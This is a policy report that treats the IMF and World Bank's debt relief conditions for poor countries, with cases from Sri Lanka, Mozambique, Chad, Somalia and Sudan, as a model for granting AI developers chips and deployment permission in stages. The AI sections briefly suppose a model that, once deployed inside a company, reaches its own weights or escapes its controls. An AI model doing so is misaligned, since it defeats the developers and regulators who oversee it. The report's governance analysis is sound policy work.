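# Debt relief conditions as a model for conditional access to AI deployment and computing power

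## What conditionality is, and what it would mean for AI developers

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on whether the recipient takes specified actions. Its best-known user is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that have trouble paying their foreign bills. From 1996, the IMF, the World Bank and other creditors also applied it to debt relief through the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative, under which they cancelled poor countries' debts in stages in return for reforms.

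Companies that build advanced AI also depend on things that others can withhold, chiefly specialised chips, data centres and, where the law requires it, permission to release a model. Governments or suppliers could in principle grant these in stages too, as a developer shows that it has adopted safety practices. The comparison with debt relief is this report's own, and no published work is known to apply the HIPC scheme to AI. Writers on AI have more often used nuclear safeguards and carbon permits as models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) likens controls on AI chips to controls on nuclear materials, and *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph) proposes tradable permits for computing power.

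### A house and a loan

Someone who borrows to build her own house seldom gets the whole sum at the start. The bank pays for the foundations, sends a surveyor to inspect them, and only then pays for the walls. If the walls are crooked, the bank delays the money for the roof.

The IMF lends to governments in much the same way. In March 2023, after an economic crisis in Sri Lanka, the IMF's Executive Board approved a loan to the country of about $3 billion, payable in instalments over four years. On 9 April 2026, IMF staff and the government agreed on the terms for the next instalment. The IMF (2026) announced that day that the Board's approval depended on Sri Lanka first restoring fuel and electricity prices that covered the cost of supply. Sri Lanka had raised electricity tariffs by an average of 10.9% on 31 March, but according to the IMF's *Sri Lanka Fifth and Sixth Reviews Under the Extended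 Arrangement* (2026), the increase left out part of the rise in fuel costs, and the regulator had to issue a further revision. Sri Lanka met the pricing requirement, and the Board released about $695 million on 27 May (IMF, 2026).

Sri Lanka had meanwhile missed other conditions. One barred it from falling behind on foreign debt payments, but a cybercrime incident had left $2.5 million owed to the Australian government unpaid since November. Sri Lanka asked for a waiver, meaning a decision to grant the benefit despite a missed condition. It pointed to the small size of the breach (0.002% of national income) and promised new payment procedures by the end of June and a new debt management system by the end of August. The Board agreed, according to the Daily FT's *$ 2.5 m Treasury cyber heist*. Sri Lanka still got the money, although it had also broken a standing condition against new import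 restrictions and failed to meet six of the 22 reform measures due by the end of February.

### Conditions, duties and promises

The woman building her house must also obey the building code whether or not she borrows, and the authorities can punish her for breaking it. The bank's conditions apply only if she wants its money, and if she misses one, the bank withholds the money.

The IMF deliberately keeps loan conditions separate from contractual obligations. Under its *Guidelines on Conditionality*, which its Board adopted in 2002, a lending arrangement is a decision of the Board and not an international agreement, and its documents avoid contractual language. Sri Lanka therefore broke no treaty with the IMF when it missed the Australian payment. It still owed Australia the money, whatever the Board decided about the waiver.

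AI policy includes both legal duties and conditions on benefits. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to notify the government when they trained models above a certain size. That was a legal duty, and companies received no benefit for complying. A licence to buy chips, granted only if the buyer agrees to guard them, is a benefit with a condition attached. Permission to release a model falls between the two, because a government can attach conditions to release only once the law forbids release without permission. A developer that dislikes those conditions can only stay out of that market, whereas a country that dislikes the IMF's terms can try to borrow elsewhere.

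The timing of a condition matters as much as its legal form. The price changes in Sri Lanka were prior actions, which the borrower must take before any benefit is released, so the lender can see that they have been done before it pays. The new debt management system was a promise. When a lender accepts a promise, it pays first, and if the borrower then does nothing, it can only withhold the next instalment. Once it has paid the last instalment, it has nothing left to withhold.

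In one influential economic model of the 1980s, a lender combines debt relief with conditions, and both sides benefit. Dreher (2004) points out in *IMF Conditionality* that this result holds only if someone can enforce the conditions. Otherwise, the government in the model does best to take the money and ignore them. Prior actions, which a government must complete before it receives the money, avoid that problem but strain governments with few capable officials. Dreher also reports that countries often had to take prior actions that were not critical to their programmes, simply to demonstrate willingness.

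A lender can also apply the test even earlier, so that countries qualify before they need help. Federico (2001), in *IMF Conditionality*, uses a formal model to argue that only conditions set before a crisis can stop a borrower from taking excessive risks in the expectation of a rescue. The IMF tried a similar approach in 1999 with a credit line that countries had to sign up for in advance. Dreher judges that its design made it unworkable, and the IMF let it expire in 2003.

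### Why a lender attaches conditions

One reason for attaching conditions to a loan is to protect the lender's money. The IMF cannot repossess a country the way a bank can repossess a house. Federico describes its conditions as a substitute for collateral, because a government that repairs its finances will be able to repay. However, Phenomenal World's *The Origins of Conditionality* (2024) points out that countries rarely fail to repay the IMF, and Dreher notes that they repay even when they have not carried out the conditions, so it is hard to credit the conditions for repayment.

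Lenders also want to change policy. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Understanding the Design and Impact of Conditionality* calls this using money to "buy reform", and notes that others call it bribery. Conditions can work because governments are usually divided. A finance minister may favour a reform that parliament is blocking, and a condition means the country could lose the money if parliament keeps blocking it. The standard objection is that a government will carry out a reform it wants without being paid, and will drop one it doesn't want once it has the money. That would be close to decisive if governments were united. Companies are divided in the same way. A security team that keeps losing budget arguments to a product team might start winning them if the next delivery of chips depended on the outcome.

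The remaining motive is to send a signal. Private investors cannot easily tell a government that means to reform from one that only says so, and an IMF programme may help them do this. The evidence that private money follows the IMF's is mixed, according to the Evaluation Office, and the signal weakens if the IMF grants waivers often. Dreher suggests that if the signal is what matters, the IMF could set conditions without lending, which would free it from the conflict between paying out promised money and judging whether the borrower has earned it. He also gives the counterargument that people may trust the IMF's judgement more when it has money at stake.

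A scheme's designers have to decide which of these purposes matters most, because each calls for different rules. Conditions that serve as a signal need to be fairly rigid, as the Evaluation Office observes, while conditions that guide a government's policy need to adapt as events change. In the case of the Sri Lankan waiver, a lender worried about repayment would be foolish to withhold $695 million over a missed $2.5 million, but an investor who sees waivers every year will stop learning anything from the IMF's approval.

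A lender's motive of protecting its money mostly doesn't apply to AI, since a chip maker is selling, not lending. A government that attached conditions to chips would be protecting the public from harm. If it misjudged a developer, the harm would fall on people who had no part in the agreement.

### Compute, deployment and who controls them

Compute means the specialised chips and data centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from data, which produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, and training one takes thousands of chips working together.

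Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the data and algorithms that also go into a model. Large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, anyone can count chips and measure what they do, and very few companies make them. In the figures the researchers gathered, Nvidia designed over 90% of the processors that data centres used for AI, Taiwan's TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced under contract in 2020, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the machines needed to make them. Those shares may have changed since.

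Any of these companies could withhold compute by declining to sell. Cloud companies, which rent out chips over the internet, could also withhold it, and they can cut off a customer without recovering any hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market outside China in 2024. But most of the major AI developers were either subsidiaries of these three companies or had computing partnerships with them, so a cloud company that enforced a safety condition would often hurt its own investment. Governments of exporting countries have less of a conflict of interest, and they can forbid a sale that the seller wants to make. The United States did so in October 2022, when it barred the sale of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations.

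Deployment means putting a model into use, inside the company or for the public. Sastry and colleagues argue that a dangerous model could do harm before any customer sees it, and perhaps more than it would after release, since a model running inside the company may be able to reach private code and its own weights. A regulator with legal authority can withhold permission to deploy, but that is harder to enforce than a refusal to supply chips. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, and someone who has stolen the weights will not apply for permission. Cloud companies also have some control over deployment, because serving millions of users takes many chips. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that running models, rather than training them, made up 90% of its AI workload.

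### What could count as a safety reform

A safety reform here means a change in how a developer tests, guards or reports on its models that lowers the risk of serious harm and that an outsider can verify. The IMF's guidelines offer a useful standard for verification, under which a condition that can stop payment must be specific, open to objective monitoring and reasonably within the borrower's control. Three candidate reforms from AI policy meet that standard to different degrees.

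Outside testing, in which evaluators from another organisation examine a model for dangerous abilities, is fairly easy to verify because records show whether the test took place, though deciding whether the model is safe still requires judgement. Protection of model weights against theft is harder to verify. An inspector can confirm that security measures exist, but the absence of a known theft is little evidence that they work. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the authorities when a model causes harm or escapes its controls. The developer that files the most reports may be the most honest one, and withholding chips from it would give other developers a reason not to report incidents.

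### Five questions for every case

Debt relief programmes and chip licences look nothing alike on paper. Five questions make it possible to set them side by side.

1. What is withheld? It may be money, chips, cloud access or permission. The threat is only as strong as the recipient's lack of other sources.

2. What is required? The IMF distinguishes between conditions on actions and conditions on outcomes. When Sri Lanka's regulator revised the electricity tariff, that was an action; tax revenue above an agreed floor was an outcome. An AI developer could likewise have to submit a model for testing, or have to show that the model passed.

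3. Who checks, and with whose information? IMF staff monitor the conditions but rely heavily on what governments report. Errors in Sri Lanka's reports of its unpaid bills had earlier led the IMF to release money for which the country did not qualify.

4. What follows a missed condition? Payment may stop, or the giver may wait, change the target or grant a waiver. Under its guidelines the IMF may waive a missed performance criterion (the kind of condition that stops payment) only if it expects the programme to succeed anyway, because the breach was small or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action.

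5. What can be taken back? A cloud company can end access at once, but chips stay where the buyer put them, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. The recipient may be able to go back on its side of the bargain as well. A government that froze public wages to satisfy the IMF could raise them after the loan ended, whereas one that had sold a state mining company would struggle to buy it back. Most safety practices are closer to the wage freeze: a developer could dismiss its outside testers the month after its last chips arrived.

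## How the debt relief scheme for poor countries worked

The HIPC Initiative cancelled debts permanently, whereas a country has to repay an IMF loan. The cancellation became final only after years of reform.

By 1995, the Paris Club, a group of mostly rich governments that renegotiates the debts of countries in difficulty, was already cancelling up to two-thirds of eligible debt. This was not enough, partly because many countries owed most of their debt to international institutions. Uganda owed them 83% of its debt. According to the IMF and World Bank's *Debt Relief for Poverty Reduction* (2001), the 1996 scheme was the first to include all of the international institutions, Paris Club governments, other governments and commercial lenders.

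### Eligibility and the first track record

To be eligible, a country had to be poor enough to borrow on easy terms from both the IMF and the International Development Association (IDA), the arm of the World Bank that serves the poorest countries. Its debts also had to be unsustainable even after the Paris Club's usual relief.

The country also had to start an economic reform programme, normally with IMF support, before a deadline. The creditors set the deadline to keep the scheme from becoming permanent and to discourage governments from borrowing in the hope of later relief. Countries moved more slowly than expected, so the creditors extended the deadline several times before letting it take effect at the end of 2006. The IMF's *Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative and Multilateral Debt Relief Initiative (MDRI)* (2019) explains that countries already on the list could still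 go through the process, with no time limit.

A country then had to build a first track record, normally three years of good performance under programmes that the IMF and World Bank supported. It could count years from before the scheme began. It also had to clear any overdue payments to the IMF or the World Bank.

From 1999 the government also had to write a poverty reduction strategy paper, or at least an interim version, before it could qualify. The government prepared this three-year plan in consultation with its citizens. The plan described who was poor and why, set goals with annual targets, and estimated what the policies would cost. The requirement was meant to increase ownership, the government's own commitment to the reforms. However, IMF and World Bank staff assessed each paper, and the two institutions also decided on the country's debt relief.

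### The decision point and the calculation

At the decision point, the Boards of the IMF and the World Bank decided whether the country qualified and how much relief it would get. They also set the reforms it had to carry out to receive the full amount.

The amount of relief depended on the present value of the country's debt. Poor countries often borrow at very low interest and repay over decades, so the face value of their debt exaggerates the burden. Present value is the amount that would have to be invested today, at the market interest rate, to cover all the future payments as they fall due. For example, if the market rate is 5%, an interest-free loan of $100 million due in full in ten years has a present value of about $61 million, because that sum invested today would grow to $100 million by then. In June 1999, Uganda's debt had a face value of $3,217 million but a present value of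 $1,748 million.

Staff then compared the debt with the country's annual exports, which earn the foreign currency needed to repay it. The IMF's *Establishment of a Trust for Special Poverty Reduction and Growth Operations* (1997), as later amended, sets the sustainable level of debt at 150% of those exports.

Suppose that a country exports $500 million a year and has debt of $1,500 million in present value. Its ratio is 300%. A target of 150% leaves $750 million of debt, so the creditors must cancel the other $750 million. Every creditor cancels the same share, which IMF and World Bank staff call the common reduction factor:

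share cancelled = 1 − (1.5 × exports ÷ debt) = 1 − (750 ÷ 1,500) = 50%

A creditor with a claim of $200 million gives up $100 million, and one with a claim of $20 million gives up $10 million.

The IMF and IDA's *Initiative for Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Second Completion Point Document* (2000) gives Uganda's exports as $728 million, averaged over three years so that one bad harvest would not distort the result. Uganda's ratio of debt to exports was 240%. To lower it to 150%, creditors had to cancel $656 million, with each giving up 37.52% of its claim. IDA's share was $357 million and the IMF's was $91 million.

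Exports were a poor guide to how much debt some very open economies could bear. Guyana's exports were slightly larger than its national income. Its debt was only 158% of exports, but 412% of government revenue. For such countries, the target was to bring debt to 250% of revenue, provided that revenue was at least 15% of national income. Without that minimum, a government could have qualified by collecting very little tax.

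### Interim relief

Some relief began at once. The IMF could pay up to 20% of its promised share each year and up to 60% in total before the completion point, or 25% and 75% in exceptional cases. The money went into an account that covered the country's payments to the IMF as they fell due. This left the government with more of its own budget to spend, though it never received the relief as cash.

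A country that later went off track stopped receiving interim relief but kept what it had already received. However, if the IMF discovered that it had paid relief on the basis of wrong information and the country had not met a condition for payment, it could take back whatever remained in the account. It would not do so if the breach was trivial, or if its Board thought the payment was still appropriate given the country's record. When a country's own policy failures delayed it for a long time, the IMF could reconsider how much relief it should get, and even whether it still qualified. These powers ended at the completion point.

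### The triggers and the completion point

To reach the completion point, a country had to carry out the reforms agreed at the decision point, known as triggers. It also needed a stable economy and had to be on track with its IMF programme. It needed a full poverty reduction strategy paper and had to have "implemented satisfactorily the strategy therein described for at least one year". A progress report had to document that year of implementation.

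The one-year minimum applies only to the strategy. A country must also perform well under its IMF programme, but the rules set no fixed length for this. A country could therefore make a year of progress on its strategy and still have to wait because its IMF programme had lapsed. According to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2002), most of the Board's directors agreed that after a lapse of more than six months, a country would have to complete one programme review, covering at least six months of policy, immediately before the completion point. The Board also kept the one-year rule, although many directors wanted exceptions where a country had met its other triggers and a delay would be expensive.

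The triggers differed by country, but the IDA and IMF's *Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative* (2001) found that they generally covered the poverty strategy, economic stability, control of public spending, and specific reforms in areas such as health, education and governance. The IMF led the monitoring of economic policy, and the World Bank led the monitoring of social policy. Both Boards had to be satisfied before the creditors released the rest of the relief. After that, the creditors could not withdraw it.

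### What changed in 1999

Several of these features date from a 1999 revision. The IMF's *A Trust for Special ESAF Operations for Heavily Indebted Poor Countries* (1997) sets out the original rules, and the IMF and World Bank's *Modifications to the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative* (1999) gives the staff's case for changing them.

| | Original rules | 1999 revision |
|---|---|---|
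| Target for debt as a share of exports | 200–250%, set for each country | 150% |
| Target for debt as a share of revenue | 280% | 250% |
| Figures used to set the amount | Forecasts for the completion point | Actual data at the decision point |
| IMF relief before the completion point | None | Normally up to 60% of its share |
| Time between the two points | Normally three years | Depends on the reforms |
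| Countries expected to qualify | 29 | 36 |
| Expected cost in present value | $12.5 billion | $27.4 billion |

(The costs leave out Liberia, Somalia and Sudan.)

Under the original, higher target, the country with $500 million of exports would have kept between $1,000 million and $1,250 million of debt, so its creditors would have cancelled between 17% and 33% of what it owed instead of half.

The switch from forecasts to actual data also mattered. Suppose that staff had expected the same country's exports to reach $600 million by the completion point. Even with a target of 150%, a calculation based on that forecast would have left the country with $900 million of debt and cancelled only $600 million. A country would therefore have received less relief because it was likely to grow. Using actual data also meant that the amount of relief no longer depended on how long the second stage lasted.

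Under the original rules, a country normally needed six years of good performance, three before the decision point and three after it. The IMF could shorten the second period for strong performers, and Uganda's lasted only one year. The revision replaced this timetable with a "floating" completion point, which a country reached when it carried out the agreed reforms. Staff thought this would reward speed and give governments control over the pace.

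Supporters of flexible timing had some evidence. The World Bank had already made loans whose instalments it paid whenever the borrower finished a reform, and its evaluation department found that countries with these loans did better than similar countries without them. But the loans also carried about half the usual number of conditions, so the countries may have done better because of the flexible timing or because they had fewer conditions to meet.

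The IMF reported that some members of its Board worried that creditors would attach more ambitious reforms to a floating completion point and so cause delays, while others doubted that the scheme would treat countries equally. IMF staff acknowledged that interim relief might make the completion point less important. A government that had already received 60% of its relief had less to gain by hurrying. It still had a reason to finish, because interim relief could stop and only reaching the completion point secured the rest. Even so, by the end of March 2002, 26 countries had reached the decision point but only four had reached the completion point, and the IMF's directors called progress slow.

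### Mozambique's triggers

Mozambique went through the scheme twice. It completed the original version in June 1999, and in April 2000 it reached a new decision point under the revised rules. The IMF and IDA's *Decision Point Document for the Enhanced Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative* (2000) lists what it had to do. It had to finish a full poverty reduction strategy paper, keep to its IMF programme and make "satisfactory progress" on twelve measures:

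- **Poverty strategy:** profiles of poverty in each region, and a revised three-year policy plan with economic forecasts.
- **Social policy:** a new strategic plan for health, action on the national HIV/AIDS plan, and a larger share of day-to-day spending for health and education.
- **Public sector:** quarterly reports on actual spending, a review of tax and customs exemptions, a plan for reforming the public sector, and a policy on the remaining state companies.
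- **Law and regulation:** a strategic plan for the justice system, a draft commercial code, and rules for private companies in telecommunications and energy.

Ten of the twelve conditions called for a plan, report, review, draft or set of rules. Staff could easily check whether such a document existed, but a plan for the courts did not show that the courts worked. Staff also gave particular attention to results in health and education, using figures largely from the Mozambican government.

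When the Boards approved the completion point on 25 September 2001, the IMF (2001) published the main results.

| Condition | How staff and the Boards checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full poverty reduction strategy paper | Joint assessment by IMF and World Bank staff | Ministers approved the paper in April 2001, and staff judged the strategy sound |
| IMF programme | Periodic reviews against numerical targets | Mozambique met all the targets for the end of 2000, and the Board completed its third review on 20 September 2001 |
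| Vaccination against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Coverage figures, with a target of 80% | Coverage rose from 77% to 92% |
| Trained staff in health posts | Share of posts with trained staff, with a target of 90% | The share rose from 86% to 93% |
| Primary education | Enrolment figures, with a target of at least one percentage point a year | Enrolment rose substantially |
| Quarterly spending reports | Publication | The government now published them |
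| Plan for the justice system | Completion by the end of 2000 | Late, with a new date of the end of 2001 |

Mozambique received irrevocable relief although it had missed one of its deadlines, the backlog of court cases was growing, and businesses were complaining about corruption. The government explained that it had broadened the plan to cover the wider legal system. The Boards did not need to grant a waiver, because the condition was satisfactory progress on the measures as a whole. Severe floods had also hit the country in early 2000, and staff had promised to take them into account.

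The one-year rule would have caused a longer delay, since only five months passed between the ministers' approval of the strategy and the completion point. But the rules allowed the IMF to be more flexible in judging countries that had started under the original scheme, including Mozambique.

Mozambique's government had hoped to reach the completion point in March 2001, six months before it did. The delay probably cost it little in the short run, because the Paris Club had agreed to postpone all payments until the completion point. In November 2001, Paris Club members cancelled $2,270 million of the $2,800 million in debt that they treated and rescheduled the rest, according to the Paris Club's *Mozambique* (2001).

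### The 2005 initiative

The HIPC Initiative reduced countries' debts to a manageable level but did not eliminate them. In 2005, the G8 group of large economies proposed that the IMF, IDA and the African Development Fund cancel all remaining debts owed to them by countries past the completion point. The resulting Multilateral Debt Relief Initiative gives those countries 100% relief on eligible debts to the three institutions, according to the IMF's *Debt Relief Under the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative* (2023). The Inter-American Development Bank added similar relief for five countries in 2007.

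Suppose the country with $1,500 million of debt owed $900 million of it to the three institutions. The HIPC Initiative would halve that to $450 million, and the 2005 initiative would cancel the rest if all of it were eligible. The country would then owe only $300 million, all to other creditors. This second step would lower its ratio of debt to exports from 150% to 60%. In practice, some debt did not qualify. For example, the IMF cancelled only loans outstanding at the end of 2004, so countries still had to repay later loans.

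This made the completion point worth much more to countries that had not yet reached it. Those that had reached it did not have to repeat the two stages. Uganda had reached its completion point in 2000, and IMF staff confirmed in *Uganda* (2005) that the country met the criteria and recommended immediate relief.

The IMF estimated in 2019 that the HIPC Initiative cost creditors $76.2 billion and the 2005 initiative another $43.3 billion, both in present value at the end of 2017. According to the World Bank's *Relieving the World's Poorest Countries of Unmanageable Debt Burdens*, 37 countries have received the full relief, most recently Somalia.

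### Creditors who did not deliver

The calculation assumed that every creditor would cancel the same share, but neither the IMF nor the World Bank could force other creditors to take part. Before releasing its own relief, the IMF required "satisfactory assurances" that the others would contribute. In Uganda's case, staff proposed to treat this condition as met once the African Development Bank confirmed its participation. The bank and the creditors that had already agreed, at least in principle, held about 94% of the debt. This kept a small creditor from blocking the agreement, but it also let one refuse to take part without losing anything.

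Under the original scheme, Uganda failed to reach debt relief agreements with most of its creditor governments outside the Paris Club. Only Rwanda and Tanzania agreed, and both were poor enough to be candidates for debt relief themselves. Some of the others sent Uganda statements of what it owed and indicated that they were unwilling to cancel any of it.

International institutions and the Paris Club were responsible for about 85% of the total cost of relief for the 36 countries that had completed the scheme by 2019, and they had delivered over 99% of their share. The IMF found that governments outside the Paris Club had delivered only about 51% of their $4.9 billion share, leaving roughly $2.4 billion missing. Creditors responsible for about 43% of that $4.9 billion had given either nothing or less than 40% of the relief expected of them. China had delivered 85% of its $439 million, although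 it is often thought of as a reluctant creditor. The United Arab Emirates had gone from delivering 11% of its share to 81% in two years, so some of the missing relief was only late.

Commercial lenders, whose share was $3.8 billion, also took little part, and some sued the debtor countries for repayment. In 2002 the IMF's directors complained that some governments were trying to sell their claims to investors, who might then sue.

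A creditor that holds out can gain from the scheme, because relief from other creditors leaves the country better able to pay it. If creditors with 10% of the $1,500 million refused to take part, the country would be left with $825 million of debt instead of $750 million, a ratio of 165%, even if it had carried out every reform. The IMF and the World Bank could do little more than try to persuade such creditors to take part.

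## Chad, Somalia and Sudan: three countries under the same rules

Mozambique took 17 months to get from its second decision point to irrevocable relief. Under the same revised rules, Chad took almost 14 years and Somalia nearly four. Sudan reached its decision point in June 2021 and had not reached irrevocable relief by late 2026.

| Country | Decision point | Completion point | Time between the two | Triggers met |
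|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | April 2000 | September 2001 | 1 year 5 months | "Satisfactory progress" overall |
| Chad | May 2001 | April 2015 | 13 years 11 months | 11 of 15 |
| Somalia | March 2020 | December 2023 | 3 years 9 months | 13 of 14 |
| Sudan | June 2021 | Not reached | Over 5 years so far | Process suspended |

### Chad: four failed programmes

At its decision point, Chad was promised $170.1 million of relief in present value, or 30% of its debt. It hoped to finish in 2004. Many of its 15 triggers were numerical targets. For example, it had to vaccinate at least 40% of children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and keep half of its permanent road network usable all year.

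The requirement to stay on track with an IMF programme delayed Chad. The IMF's *Tchad* (2015), the staff report on the completion point, describes four failures. Under a loan approved in 2000, Chad missed five conditions, and the IMF could not complete the sixth review. Under the next loan, approved in 2005, the IMF completed no reviews because the government overspent heavily and its plans for its oil revenue were uncertain. In 2008 and 2009 Chad tried two staff-monitored programmes, in which a government follows an agreed plan under IMF supervision but receives no loan. Both failed. Chad finally built the record it needed through a third monitored programme, in 2013, and a new loan in August 2014.

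War is one explanation for why reform stalled in Chad. The government fought rebels from Darfur between 2006 and 2008, and reform resumed only after Chad made peace with Sudan in 2010.

Another explanation is that Chad had little to gain by hurrying. By 2005 the IMF had paid 60% of its $18 million share as interim relief, and the European Union and the OPEC Fund, a development lender, delivered all of theirs before the completion point. The 2005 initiative added $745 million to the relief on offer, but spread over 39 years that averages only $19 million a year. Chad had also begun exporting oil in 2003. When the oil price collapsed in late 2014, the government expected to lose roughly $1 billion in revenue in a single year, equal to about 11% of the non-oil economy. A government with that much oil money at stake would hardly reorganise its budget for $19 million a year. However, Chad still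 had its oil after 2010 and completed the scheme anyway, which suggests that war was the bigger obstacle.

Chad finished with four triggers unmet:

- **Sexually transmitted infections:** Chad had to treat at least 30,000 cases of genital ulcers and 40,000 of urethritis a year. By 2015 far fewer people had these infections, so the targets no longer made sense.
- **Ploughs:** At least 26% of farming households had to own one. The share had reached 40% in 2009, but the government then switched to distributing tractors and stopped counting ploughs.
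- **Final accounts:** The government had to adopt its final accounts for 2000 and 2001 before the budgets for 2002 and 2003. It sent them to parliament in 2004, and nothing it did afterwards could meet the original deadlines.
- **Schools:** The share of primary pupils repeating a year had to fall from 26% to 22%. It fell to 24%, and staff blamed population pressure, including the arrival of refugees.

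Chad asked for waivers on all four, and the staff supported the request. The Boards approved the completion point on 27 and 28 April 2015, and the IMF (2015) announced $1.1 billion of relief in total. On 27 April the IMF's Board also waived two conditions that Chad had missed under a separate loan, according to an IMF (2015) statement. The government had borrowed too much at home and spent too little on social programmes for the poor.

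The waivers on the triggers were fairly easy to defend, since only the school target was a clear shortfall in results. Staff were arguably more generous with some of the triggers they counted as met. One required at least 75% of health districts and health centres to be operational. Only 70% of districts were, but 86% of centres were, and staff averaged the two. Another required Chad to carry out a governance strategy for a year. Chad had adopted one in 2002, but a 2010 evaluation found that 31 of its 81 measures had not been carried out. Chad never wrote a second strategy, so staff accepted the governance chapter of its national development plan instead.

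Other targets had become too easy. Chad vaccinated 82% of children in 2013, more than twice the target, but it had nine more years than planned to do so. Some administrative reforms came only at the end. The government restarted its quarterly bulletins on public contracts in January 2014. It also had to run its computerised spending system for six months. The system began producing full reports in September 2014, about six months before staff assessed it.

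When Chad received relief in 2015, its debt was only 55% of its exports, far below the scheme's threshold of 150%. The relief was for a debt problem that staff had measured in 2000, and the Boards' policy did not allow them to reduce what they had promised just because the economy had since grown.

### Somalia: a track record built without loans

Somalia could not begin debt relief in the usual way because it was behind on payments to the IMF and the World Bank, so neither could lend to it. In August 2015 it owed the IMF about $332 million and the World Bank about $287 million in overdue payments. According to the IMF, Somalia had none of the IMF's regular member reviews between November 1989 and July 2015.

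Somalia built its record through four consecutive staff-monitored programmes between 2016 and 2020. A monitored programme counted only if its conditions were as demanding as those of a regular IMF loan. Somalia also had substantial help meeting them. The IMF carried out more than 100 technical assistance and training missions from 2013 to 2019, and the World Bank offered up to $140 million in grants in one year, before Somalia had cleared its overdue debts. Without that help, the programmes might have tested whether Somalia had enough trained officials rather than whether it was willing to reform.

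At the decision point in March 2020, Somalia's debt was 491% of exports, and creditors promised about $2.1 billion of relief in present value. Clearing its overdue debts also reopened Somalia's access to the World Bank, whose grants to the country grew to $2.2 billion by late 2023. The IMF's *Somalia* (2023) puts the IMF's interim relief at $6.7 million, or 3.5% of what the IMF had promised. Somalia therefore had far more left to earn from the IMF than Chad at the same stage. However, the World Bank and the African Development Bank had already delivered their full shares by helping to clear the overdue debts.

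Somalia's leaders interrupted the reforms by delaying a national election, and international lenders suspended their support for the government's budget. According to the Heritage Institute's *Somalias External Debt Relief Study* (2022), the lenders repeatedly told politicians that failing to conclude the election would derail debt relief. Somalia completed it in May 2022. The government approved new rules on public finances that month, enacted a tariff schedule in June, and passed an electricity law and a law on taxing oil and mining companies in the first half of 2023. The lenders' pressure may have helped, but a settled government would probably have passed more laws even without it.

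Most of Somalia's 14 triggers required a law, a regulation, an agreement or a publication. For example, the government had to publish two years of audited accounts and four quarterly debt reports, and ratify the United Nations Convention against Corruption.

The trigger Somalia missed required it to change what officials did in places it did not fully control. It had to charge the same import duties at every port. By October 2023 the new customs system was fully working in Mogadishu, the capital, and partly working in Kismayo, but it had stalled in Puntland, a member state of the federation, "due to political conditions". The reform depended partly on a regional government, and the IMF's Board granted a waiver.

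Somalia reached the completion point on 13 December 2023. According to the IMF, its external debt fell from $5.3 billion (64% of national income) at the end of 2018 to $0.6 billion (less than 6%) at the end of 2023.

Somalia took more than seven years to reach the completion point, counting from its first monitored programme in 2016. It looks much faster than Chad when measured from the decision point because it did more of the work before then.

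### Sudan: a coup after four months

Sudan moved through the scheme quickly. The IMF required at least six months of satisfactory performance under a staff-monitored programme, down from the scheme's original three years. Sudan missed some conditions during that period, partly because it was late in passing an anti-corruption law. IMF staff noted that it was taking corrective action and supported its request to reset some of the conditions.

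Sudan also had to clear its overdue debts, but could not afford to. Richer governments solved this with bridge loans, which cover a gap of a few days or weeks. France lent Sudan the money to pay the IMF. The IMF then approved a new loan of $2.5 billion, of which about $1.4 billion was available at once, according to Devex's *Sudan clears IMF hurdle on debt relief but faces long road ahead*. Sudan used part of this loan to repay France, so the IMF had in effect replaced an overdue debt with a new one. The United States and Britain provided similar bridge loans for Sudan's debts to the World Bank and the African Development Bank, and Sudan repaid these mostly from new grants.

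When Sudan reached the decision point on 29 June 2021, the World Bank (2021) put its debt at $56.2 billion in present value. Traditional debt relief would lower that to $30.9 billion, and the HIPC Initiative would take off another $23.3 billion. Further cancellations would leave Sudan owing about $6 billion. In total, the relief would be worth more than $50 billion if Sudan reached the completion point in about three years.

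On 25 October 2021, less than four months later, the Sudanese military seized power. The World Bank froze $1.8 billion in grants, and Western countries and international institutions suspended the $50 billion of relief, according to the Sudan Tribune's *Sudan seeks to restore World Bank partnership for reconstruction and debt relief* (2026). They could suspend the relief because Sudan had not reached the completion point, but they had no way to undo the clearing of its overdue debts.

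The prospect of losing $50 billion in debt relief did not prevent the coup in Sudan. It may have made a coup less likely, though a single case cannot settle that. The people who stood to gain from debt relief did not control the army. A civilian government had carried out unpopular reforms to qualify, and the suspension punished the whole country for what the army did. In Chad and Somalia, too, the finance ministry negotiated with the creditors, while armed conflict or an election dispute caused much of the delay.

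Civil war broke out in Sudan in April 2023. By the end of that year, the country's external debt had reached $66.8 billion, about half of it unpaid interest and late charges.

Sudan has been trying to restart the process. In April 2026 its officials met Britain's representative at the IMF and World Bank, who offered technical help and stressed that Sudan must keep providing data on its debts. In August a finance minister said the government had agreed a roadmap to debt relief with the IMF (Sudan Tribune, *Sudan advances public finance reforms and IMF debt relief roadmap, official says*, 2026). The two sides discussed it again in Bangkok in October (allAfrica, *Sudan and IMF Discuss Roadmap Implementation and Strengthening Technical Cooperation*, 2026).

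These accounts come largely from Sudanese officials, who have reason to sound optimistic. Sudan's 2021 IMF loan was meant to last 39 months, until about September 2024, so the country will need a new programme to satisfy the rules. It also has overdue debts again. At the October meetings it agreed with the OPEC Fund to seek another bridge loan, according to allAfrica's *Le pays cherche à régler ses arriérés auprès du Fonds OPEP* (2026).

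### Debt after the completion point

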